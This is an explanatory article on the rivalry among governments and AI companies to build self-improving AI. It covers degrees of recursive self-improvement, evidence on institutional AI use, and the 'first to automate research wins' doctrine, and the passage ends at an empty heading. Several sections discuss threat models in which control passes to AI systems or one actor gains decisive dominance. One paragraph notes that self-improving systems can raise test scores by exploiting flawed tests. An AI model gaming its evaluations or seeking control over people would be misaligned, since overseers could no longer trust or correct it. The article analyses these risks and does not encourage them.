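# Competition among governments and companies to build self-improving AI

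## What the argument says and what its terms mean

Competition to build self-improving AI is the rivalry among governments and companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) that can help develop better AI. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI build the systems. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, buy them, regulate them and use them to monitor processes and manage populations. According to one argument, companies and governments that come to depend on AI will put improving their own AI ahead of every other strategic aim, and their rivalry may then turn into a contest among the AI systems themselves. Much of the disagreement about this argument comes from its terms, especially "self-improvement", which companies use for quite different things.

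### Models, compute and agents

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers. Developers produce these numbers through training rather than writing them by hand. The developer's computers run the model on enormous quantities of text, images and practice tasks, and adjust the numbers slightly each time to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. Developers therefore understand the training procedure far better than they understand the finished model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can translate a contract, find a fault in a piece of software and suggest an experiment.

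Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, split the growth of "effective compute", which also counts gains from better algorithms, into three factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. Spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold each year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to roughly a third each year. Multiplying the three gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth, though they warn that every factor is uncertain. The third factor matters most for the argument about self-improvement, because developers can buy more hardware, but better algorithms come from research, which AI might take over.

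An AI agent is a model together with software that lets it act on a computer. Given a goal, it runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this cycle until it finishes or gets stuck. Unlike a chatbot that answers questions about a program, an agent can change the program and test it. Agents suit AI research because most of that research happens on computers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists the six phases into which OpenAI sorts the work: choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do any of this work, with or without human direction.

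### The argument in five steps

1. Institutions gain from AI. A tax office finds more fraud, an army plans its supplies faster, a software company ships more features. Staff, budgets and procedures then adjust to the system, and going back becomes expensive.
2. Rivals gain too, so relative quality matters. An army with good AI has no advantage over an army with equally good AI, and it is in trouble against one with better.
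3. Better AI improves everything the institution does with it. A new radar helps only the people who watch the sky. A better general-purpose model can improve the intelligence analysis, the logistics, the recruitment and the accounts.
4. AI can help improve AI. It can write the code for experiments, produce training data for the next model and search for more efficient algorithms.
5. So improving one's own AI comes first, because the investment pays in every department and also makes the next improvement easier. As each side relies on its AI for more of its work and more of its decisions, the rivals' AI systems increasingly decide the outcome.

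Having better AI than one's rivals matters a great deal in some uses and hardly at all in others. A hospital that reads scans more accurately, for example, benefits whatever the neighbouring hospital does. Genewein and colleagues expect the abilities of today's AI to become a cheap commodity, except in adversarial situations such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders both have reason to use the strongest system available. The argument is therefore most convincing for armed forces, intelligence services and companies that sell AI.

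Step 5 also makes two claims. The first is about priorities and follows fairly directly from the earlier steps. The second is a prediction about who will make decisions. It needs an extra premise about delegation, which means letting an AI system make a decision that a person used to make, because an institution could own the best AI and still keep people in charge of it. The usual reason for expecting delegation is speed, since a commander who waits for a committee loses to a rival whose system responds in seconds. Enough delegation may amount to a handover, in which lasting control over society's direction passes from people to AI systems, either deliberately or through gradual drift.

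Four views of where the competition leads each conflict with a different part of the argument. People who think that the first to automate AI research wins dispute the end of step 5, because they expect one side to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals, before a long contest among AI systems can develop. People who think that racing defeats its own purpose dispute the word "so" in step 5, because they think putting one's own AI first creates dangers that outweigh the institution's gains. Those who expect control of the contest to pass to AI systems accept most of the chain but dispute that step 1 stays true, since the institution may no longer be the party that gains. Those who put wide use first dispute step 3, because they think a better model improves nothing until the technology has spread into everyday use across an economy or a state,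 a process called diffusion.

How much step 4 is worth to a developer depends on its capability lead, meaning how far it is ahead of another developer in months or in measured ability. Spillover, the passing of advances to rivals through publication, copying, hiring or theft, shrinks that lead. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Step 2 explains why this is hard to do alone, since a developer that slows down loses ground to those that do not.

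### Three degrees of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. It is "full" when no human takes part. AI's role can range from completing a line of code to designing its own replacement, and it helps to divide this range into three degrees.

At the lowest degree, AI is a tool for researchers. A person decides what to try, asks a model for some code, checks it and runs the experiment. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that for years researchers have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity calls this pattern "weak recursion" and gives examples from other technologies,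 such as smiths who used iron to make more iron and railways that carried the material for further railways.

At the middle degree, AI leads whole tasks under human supervision. Anthropic counts its model Claude as leading a task when Claude can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", and in September 2026 the company put about a quarter of its model research and development in that category. OpenAI has announced something similar, an automated "research intern". OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

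At the highest degree, AI builds its successor without human involvement. It would have to cover all six phases of research, including choosing the direction, which OpenAI's agents seldom do, according to Help Net Security. Hyperdimensional calls this "strong recursion" and distinguishes it from supervised work by asking who specifies the tasks. By that test, an agent that works for a week without help on a problem a manager chose is still supervised.

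A group of Chinese researchers proposed a finer scale, with five levels, in a September 2026 preprint, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. Near the top of their scale, a system finds its own weaknesses, works out how to fix them and finally improves the process by which it improves. The researchers also warn that, at any degree of self-improvement, a system can raise its test scores by exploiting flaws in the tests, so the process can continue without producing a better model.

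The degrees describe who does the work and don't specify how fast progress is. Anthropic's own warning line is based on speed, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. A company could cross that line with people supervising every project. A fully automatic loop, on the other hand, might yield very little if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

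### What the companies mean by the phrase

Neither the companies nor the people who report on them keep these degrees apart. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote in October 2025 that the field had not reached "self-improving AI" and was at the stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Clark reserved the term for something beyond what existed then, but OpenAI now uses it much more broadly. The November 2026 update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines recursive self-improvement as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems", which would include the partial improvements Clark described and a good deal of ordinary coding assistance. In the same update, OpenAI uses "full RSI" for the far end of the range and cautions that its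 reporting should not be read as an intention to pursue it.

Press accounts of the same text can describe different degrees of self-improvement. On 6 September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a post that called for "extreme caution". According to Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Pachocki expects AI systems to increasingly help improve the systems that follow them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that he expects AI to soon improve itself without human intervention. The first forecast had arguably come true by the time of the post, while the second would be a historic event if it did.

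Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* switches between the two meanings. It defines recursive self-improvement as AI designing and testing the next generation without significant human intervention, but then says it is "already entering practical application" because Claude writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. Writing code does not meet that definition because it is only one part of one phase of the research.

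No leading developer had publicly claimed the highest degree by late November 2026. OpenAI wrote that month that humans "are still central to AI development", and in September it had said that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, but that definition concerns speed and does not imply that people have left the loop. Elon Musk has gone furthest, saying in March 2026 that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" at xAI, that the process was not yet fully automatic, and that it might become so by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI has rejected the aim of an unlimited system with high degrees of autonomy. At Google DeepMind, Genewein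 and colleagues write that the automation of AI research by AI "has only just begun".

Public statements are imperfect evidence of what happens inside a company. The fullest outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional sees "almost no evidence" of strong recursion in that assessment or in the companies' own figures. Someone who works at OpenAI is hardly a neutral judge, but the companies' descriptions of their own work also suggest this conclusion.

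### From Good's machine to a rivalry

The idea of the loop is much older than the companies. In 1951, Alan Turing thought that machines able to learn would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, proposed the mechanism. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and, for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

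Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its standard form. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first step seems sound, because if people managed to design the machine, a better designer can presumably design a better one. But an explosion also requires each gain in ability to outweigh the added difficulty of the next gain, and this does not follow from Good's definition.

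Good's famous passage ends by calling the machine the last invention that people need ever make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote it usually leave out the condition that follows, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says human survival depends on building the machine early. Good also made an economic case for the machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that a machine with human intelligence was pointless, since people already produce human brains by having children. Good granted that a machine that only matched a person would be uneconomical, but replied that for perhaps double the cost the machine would be ultraintelligent.

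This passage does not mention competing builders. Good brought them up in a biographical note that he wrote in 1998 for an award from a computing society and that Barrat found among his papers. In the note, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence should now read "extinction". His reason was that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over".

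A lone builder who doubts that the machine will be docile can wait, but a builder with competitors who waits alone gives them the lead. If the AI is good enough, institutions that leave more work and more decisions to it will also outperform cautious competitors, and their practices will spread even if nobody prefers them. Competition also makes the loop matter much sooner. Good's intelligence explosion needed a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, but between two close rivals, AI that speeds up research slightly more than the other side's AI is already worth paying for. The five-step argument can therefore begin to apply while AI is still only a tool for researchers.

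## Why governments and companies invest in AI

The argument begins with the claim that institutions gain from AI, which depends a good deal on how they use it. The three most important uses here are monitoring processes, managing populations and improving products. In each, a system uses past records to make a prediction, and a person or program acts on it. The gain comes from the action, so even a tax office that predicted evasion perfectly would collect no extra tax without audits.

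### Monitoring processes

In a factory, sensors record a machine's vibration, temperature and power use. A model trained on records from machines that later broke down estimates the chance that this one will fail soon, so the maintenance crew can replace a worn part before it breaks and stops the production line. Companies use similar models on sales and shipping records to decide when to order earlier or change a route. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 managers and employees by the consultancy McKinsey. About four in ten of those whose organisations use AI in supply chain management said that it had lowered costs there, mostly by 10% or less.

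Those figures are respondents' own estimates. Tax offices offer firmer evidence because they can measure the result of each audit in money. Better predictions could also help them collect more of the tax they are owed. According to the American Bar Foundation's *Modernizing Tax Administration with Predictive Algorithms*, the US tax authority projected a gap of about $696 billion between taxes owed and received for 2022, and it lacks the technology to estimate accurately which taxpayers are likely to underpay.

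In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used Italian records to estimate how much money better-chosen audits could bring in. They had about 19 million tax returns from sole proprietors for 2007 to 2012, and the results of 257,701 audits. Italy audits only about 2% of such returns, so the choice matters. The researchers gave a random forest, a model made up of 1,000 decision trees, each business's reported income, costs, assets, sector and location, along with what past audits had found. Each tree sorts returns into groups through a series of tests, such as whether costs exceed a certain amount, and predicts that each return's evasion will equal the average that auditors found in its group. The model then averages the predictions of all the trees.

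The model was good at finding audits that were hardly worth doing. The tenth of audits with the lowest predicted evasion had produced only 3.1% of all the evasion detected. Choosing replacements is harder, because nobody knows what an audit of an unaudited return would have found. The researchers therefore used returns that the Italian agency had passed over in one year but audited later, within a five-year time limit. Replacing the least promising tenth of audits with the most promising of these later ones raised detected evasion by 39% and the amount that taxpayers actually paid back by 29%. A more cautious test replaced the same tenth with audits of average yield, and detected evasion rose by 6.5%.

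The larger figure is based on the assumption that the late audits resemble the many unexamined returns. Both figures come from simulations on old data, and taxpayers may change what they report once they learn what triggers an audit.

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in Senegal in which inspectors chose half of the country's annual tax audit programme and a simple risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Inspectors were less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, and these audits detected 89% less evasion according to one version of the paper's abstract and 47% less according to another. As explanations, the researchers point to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the poor quality of the data. They estimate that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. Knebelmann,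 Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, are more hopeful about Senegal. They trace gaps in officials' performance to limited knowledge rather than collusion, and find that taxpayers facing the same bill do not mind whether an algorithm or an official set it. Prediction seems to help where the records contain more than the officials know, which was plausibly true in Italy and much less so in the Senegalese audit programme.

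### Managing populations

Governments use AI to monitor people and enforce rules. Facial recognition compares faces on camera with those of wanted people. Predictive policing software estimates where crimes are likely, and police send patrols there. Benefits agencies use models to score claims for fraud risk, and censors use them to mark posts for deletion.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most thorough measurement of whether any of this strengthens a government. The four economists combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government purchase contracts. They matched the contracts to a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms to see what the local police and other public security agencies bought in each prefecture (a large administrative district) each quarter.

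They first tested whether unrest leads to purchases. A rise of one standard deviation (the typical spread of figures around their average) in unrest preceded a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in facial-recognition purchases in the next quarter. A booming city might have both more protests and more police contracts without one causing the other, so the economists compared each prefecture with itself over time and adjusted for local income and government revenue. They also isolated the part of unrest that depends on the weather, because thunder can keep protesters at home on a day when people elsewhere in China are demonstrating but has no other obvious effect on police contracts. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras, and after acquiring the software they hired fewer officers and assigned a larger share of recruits to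 desk jobs.

Measuring the effect on later unrest takes more care, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. A plain comparison might make facial recognition look like a cause of protests. The economists therefore looked at quarters in which the weather favoured unrest, and asked whether it produced less unrest where the police already owned more AI:

unrest = a × AI owned + b × favourable weather + c × (favourable weather × AI owned) + other factors

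In the basic version, b is about 0.92 and c is about −0.23, so one additional standard deviation of AI reduces the weather's effect by a quarter. Where the police had bought cameras along with the software, the weather's effect fell by at least half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI used by hospitals, schools and banks also had no detectable effect, which counts against the idea that prefectures with more AI were simply better run.

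The evidence for this second finding is weaker than for the first. The standard error of c is about half the size of the estimate, so the true effect could be small. Beraja and colleagues also caution that they have not shown that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end before governments had language models.

Language models extend the method from faces to text. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of about 133,000 pieces of online content for training a language model to flag sensitive material. The content included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers extorting money from businesses. A keyword filter misses complaints that avoid its keywords, but a language model may catch them. The leak did not establish who had built the system or how well it worked.

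Police in democracies use some of the same technology. In London, the Metropolitan Police parks vans whose cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. By the force's count, the cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and led to 962 arrests. Ten alerts were false, eight of them for Black people. Officers would have found some of the people they arrested without the cameras, and the number of arrests does not show whether crime fell.

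### Two warnings from benefits offices

The best-known failures of automated administration involved less AI than their reputation suggests. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The system would average this to A$1,000 a fortnight, find A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and demand money back. The person then had to prove the error, often with payslips from years before.

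The Australian government raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people under Robodebt before it dropped the scheme and refunded what it had collected. In 2023, a royal commission condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal. Robodebt matched records and calculated averages, without any machine learning. Officials had used averaging before, but staff usually checked the result, and the expected savings came largely from removing that check.

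AI played a larger part in the Dutch childcare benefits affair than in Robodebt. The Dutch affair brought down the government in January 2021. The tax authority had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay years of support. A self-learning model helped decide whom officials examined by scoring applications for risk, with lack of Dutch citizenship as one indicator. Officials made the ruinous demands under a rule that a small error could cost a family the whole benefit. A better model would not have fixed that rule or Robodebt's arithmetic. In both countries, the system applied one mistake to a very large number of people, who had few ways to get their cases reviewed.

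### Improving products

Companies that sell online can test a change before they adopt it. They show the new version to a randomly chosen share of users and the old version to the rest. Because the assignment is random, any difference in behaviour beyond normal variation comes from the change. In 2012 Microsoft tested a small change to how its search engine Bing displayed advertisement headlines, an idea that had been a low priority for months. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Recommendation systems automate part of this process. They predict which film or product a user will choose, record what the user does, and use that record to improve later predictions.

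AI also writes the product itself when the product is software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write alongside the developer; and agents that take a task and work alone.

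With all three, the number of "commits", or bundles of related changes to the code, rose by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and the number of finished releases rose by 30%. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* notes that the last figure leaves out the agents that work alone, because they cannot release software directly. In four large app marketplaces, the supply of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not grow in any of them.

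Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes, testing and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, which means that more of the one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort that turns it into a product, and give the two equal weight:

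output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When A and H are both 1, output is 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, while H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even if A became infinite, output would reach only 1.26. The 180% rise therefore delivers almost all the benefit available from increasing A, and further progress must come from the human stages. Eastwood reports that Demirer advises making teams smaller and moving people to the end of the process, where finished code piles up.

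Adopters may differ from other developers in ways that the matching misses, although the two groups' activity trends did not diverge before adoption. More importantly for the argument about self-improvement, the study does not cover software that organisations write for their own use, such as the code an AI company uses to train its next model. That code needs no customers, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

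### The loop through money and data

When people use an AI system, its developer earns revenue and collects records of that use. The revenue pays for a better system, the records help train it, and the better system attracts more use. This loop is older and more ordinary than recursive self-improvement, since it works even when people do all the research.

The second half of *AI-tocracy* examines how police contracts affect Chinese firms. A police contract brings a firm money, as well as data that few private customers could supply. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people. Beraja and colleagues looked at firms that won their first contract from a public security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of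 48.6%. Many of the additional products were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to begin exporting. Contracts from other public bodies in the same places also brought in money but had a smaller effect, so the difference may well come from the police data, although the study does not prove this.

The last step, in which a better product leads back to more use, is less certain in this case. Police bought the software after unrest, so if it prevents unrest, it also removes one of the reasons for buying it.

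Companies that use AI but don't develop it can still run a smaller self-improvement loop. Shivam (2026), in *Self-improving AI systems are emerging, but not in the way people expected*, describes Microsoft's Frontier Tuning, in which models learn from an organisation's workflows, data and judgements of quality. He suggests that two businesses starting from the same model could diverge widely if only one keeps refining it. The forecast is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

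More data of the same kind becomes less and less useful. In an experiment on users, random error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many. If 10,000 users are enough to detect a difference of 4%, a difference of 2% takes 40,000 and a difference of 1% takes 160,000. Another thousand users therefore help a small company far more than a very large one, which hardly benefits. More data remains useful for longer when events are rare, since a large company sees them more often, and when behaviour changes, as it does when fraudsters learn to avoid last year's model.

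Usage data gives the leading company a smaller advantage than its volume suggests, partly because some data is of little use in any quantity. More copies of a business's official accounts, for example, will not reveal sales kept off the books. A self-improving system also needs a way to tell whether it got something right. Tests can do this quickly for software, but Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, considers verification a major barrier to self-improving systems in other fields, according to Shivam. Revenue is more flexible than usage data, because a company can spend it on whatever is holding the system back.

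### Gains that lag behind the spending

If AI helped institutions as much as the investment in it implies, it should have raised company profits by now. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said that AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. That share was about the same a year earlier, even though the share of AI-using organisations that had moved beyond trials to wide deployment grew from 38% to 44%. Only about 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and also called its value significant, and that share did not grow either.

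Individual workers were more positive, with eighty percent of respondents saying that AI had made them more productive. But time saved on one task becomes profit only if the organisation puts it to use. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which draws on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, found that many had used AI to tackle annoying bottlenecks that kept workers from the tasks they valued most. Relieving these bottlenecks can improve the working day without bringing in new customers.

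Tinkoff and colleagues report that nearly three-quarters of the most successful 6% had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But the successful group has only 92 members, and thriving companies may have more money and patience for redesign. The 37% figure counts everyone who reports any gain, however small, so gains could grow within that group without changing the total, though the flat 6% suggests that few of them became large. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it may benefit from favorable results.

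Estimates for programming also differ widely. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which accompanies a study of 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this has raised code contributions by 3.6%, compared with the 180% that Demirer and colleagues found. The estimates differ partly because Demirer and colleagues measured the effect on people who adopt the newest tools, while the smaller figure describes programmers in general, many of whom use AI little or not at all.

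One in five respondents to a McKinsey survey said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The price per unit of text from a model has fallen, but companies' use has grown faster. Even so, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to invest more in AI in the coming year.

### Investing for fear of a rival

Some of this persistence has ordinary explanations. New technologies often take years to become profitable, and managers whose own work has become easier may reasonably expect financial results to improve later. The potential gains would also be very large. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues against building superhuman AI, says that companies' real aim is to replace workers, since wages make up a substantial part of a world economy of about $100 trillion.

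A company or government can also have good reason to invest in AI to avoid a loss, even when it expects no gain. Suppose a retailer could spend $5 million a year on AI. It thinks the money will probably achieve nothing, but sees a one-in-ten chance that AI will let competitors undercut it and take $60 million of its profit unless it has the same tools. Not investing would therefore cost it $6 million on average, so it spends the $5 million. Its competitors make the same calculation and invest too. If AI disappoints, as they all think likely, they will have wasted their money. If it works, they will all have it, so customers will pay lower prices and no retailer will gain an advantage over the others.

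Governments reason similarly, but with higher stakes. According to *Keep the Future Human*, states that pursue human-level AI argue in public that no major power can risk falling behind economically and scientifically, while military leaders fear that the first country to succeed could gain an insurmountable advantage. The essay is advocacy, and its account of what officials say in private is hard to check, but the public argument alone is enough to justify spending without proof of a return.

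Institutions that fear a rival do not always build their own AI. A retailer can buy the same AI as its competitors and has no need to prioritize AI over its shops. An army cannot count on buying its adversary's best system, and a company that sells AI cannot count on buying its competitors' best, so both have more reason to build their own.

Poor results do little to reduce the fear, because each institution sees only its own results. A company that has seen no results from its spending cannot tell whether its closest competitor is among the 6%, and governments know even less about what their adversaries' systems can do.

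## The view that the first to automate AI research wins

Fear of a rival is strongest among people who think the first developer to automate AI research will win outright. As Chow (2026) summarizes their reasoning in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, whoever first achieves recursive self-improvement would gain a lead that nobody could close. If so, disappointing returns from today's AI are no reason to stop investing, because the gains would come later and go to only one side. Chow reports that leading American companies have made self-improvement a priority. In China, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, told an audience of policymakers and investors in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year.

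### How a small lead could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this kind of victory its usual name, a decisive strategic advantage. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines it as an advantage large enough to dominate the whole world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage required changes over time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also take much more than the ability to destroy, because a small nuclear power can threaten terrible destruction without dominating anyone.

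Earlier inventions also gave their owners leads, but rivals usually caught up before the owners could dominate them. Bostrom thinks AI could be different if it improves fast enough from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. If that improvement takes days or weeks, the first project could finish before the second begins, whereas over decades many projects would get there at about the same time.

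Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain in *Superintelligence Strategy* where such speed might come from. They use "intelligence recursion" to mean AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. They picture a large number of these systems designing the next generation together, rather than a single program rewriting its own code. Even a tenfold speedup in research would fit a decade of AI development into one year. The first state to achieve this might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, which they compare to the Spanish conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs.

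Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quantified a similar idea in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that better algorithms make AI about 3.2 times as efficient each year, or 100,000 times over ten years. Once AI can do the work of an AI researcher, he expects a leading developer to run the equivalent of about 100 million of them, compared with the few hundred people it employs now. The research workforce would grow several hundred thousandfold, but his argument requires research to go only ten times as fast, which would fit the 100,000-fold gain into a year. Aschenbrenner concedes that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold the AI researchers back, and whether research would speed up this much is disputed.

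*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Under this doctrine, once AI does most of the research, the developer with the best AI also improves fastest, so its lead keeps growing. It then uses its AI to develop weapons, and finally uses those weapons, or the threat of them, to shut down every other AI programme. The paper quotes an early version of the idea from a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A pitch deck is meant to attract investors, so it is weak evidence of what the company believed.

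### Recommending the race and describing it

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he warns that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, because robotic police and soldiers would never turn against him. He also doubts that a treaty could hold, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, each side has much to gain by secretly breaking it.

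Aschenbrenner also thinks a large lead is the safest course. A developer two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure that its AI was under control, but a developer two months ahead would lose its lead if it did. Once an American victory was certain, in his view, Washington would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting limits on the technology. Lawfare noted in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis, so he had a financial interest in persuading people. Amadori and colleagues quote a similar argument from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail".

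Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same prize but oppose an American "Manhattan Project" to win it. In an interview with Lawfare, Hendrycks said that nobody can assume one country will have a substantial lead over the other. He and his co-authors also expect rivals to sabotage a project that seems close to success. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the approach of superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who is not developing it. A government can therefore feel pressure to join the race even if it does not want to dominate anyone.

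*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes a June 2026 report in which Anthropic wrote that slowing down would likely be a good thing. The company added that a pause would be hard to arrange because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Chow mentions critics who dismiss such warnings as marketing hype.

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks thus agree that the prize for automating AI research first is enormous, but they disagree about whether anyone can count on winning it. Even a prize that large justifies racing only if racing makes winning likely enough and does not destroy the prize's value.

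### Why better AI can beat a better project

Even an institution that does not seek world domination can have this incentive. Suppose an institution has three functions, such as fraud detection, logistics and recruitment, each worth 100 a year. With the same budget, it can either fund a special project that makes fraud detection 6% more valuable or improve its general AI model, which makes each function 3% more valuable. The project adds 6 a year and the model adds 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so the model is the better investment even though it helps fraud detection only half as much. If fraud detection were the institution's only function, the model would add just 3 and the project would be the better investment. With two functions, both options would add 6.

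A large organisation with many functions may therefore have more reason than a small specialist to put general AI ahead of any single project. But the example assumes that both options cost the same and that every department can use the better model straight away. The McKinsey survey suggests that organisations often need to redesign their work before they benefit. If the three departments got only half of the possible gain, the model would be worth 4.5 and the project would again be the better choice.

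An AI company also gets a better tool for developing its next model, whereas a tax office that buys the same model gets only the gain of 9.

### What a lead of four months is worth

A lead in time means that the follower reaches today what the leader reached some months ago. Call the lead L months, and suppose that capability doubles every T months. The leader has then doubled its capability L/T times since it was where the follower is now:

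leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/T)

For a lead of four months, the result depends heavily on the speed of progress:

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in four months | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | ⅓ | 1.26 |
| 4 months | 1 | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 | 16 |

The follower is four months behind in every row, so the leader's advantage can grow much larger even if its lead in time stays the same. Aschenbrenner's figures give an even steeper increase. At the current pace he describes, a four-month lead in algorithms makes the leader's AI about 1.5 times as efficient as the follower's. If research went ten times as fast, the same lead would make it about 46 times as efficient.

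The calculation depends above all on capability having a meaningful unit. Researchers can measure how much compute an algorithm saves, but an AI that is 16 times as efficient is not 16 times as good at planning a war. Chess has a rating scale that predicts results, so it can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose each doubling of a chess program's capability adds 60 rating points. A four-month lead is then worth 20 points when capability doubles every year and 240 points when it doubles every month. A program 20 points ahead can expect to win about 53% of the points in a match, and a program 240 points ahead about 80%, which still leaves a fifth for the follower.

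The formula also assumes that the follower stays four months behind, neither catching up by copying the leader nor falling further behind. Even then, the sixteenfold gap lasts only while progress stays fast. Suppose the leader runs out of easy improvements and its doubling time goes back from one month to twelve. The follower still has easy improvements to make, so four months later the gap has shrunk from a factor of 16 to 1.26. To gain lasting dominance, the leader would have to use its advantage before the gap shrinks or find a way to stop the follower.

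### From better AI to dominance

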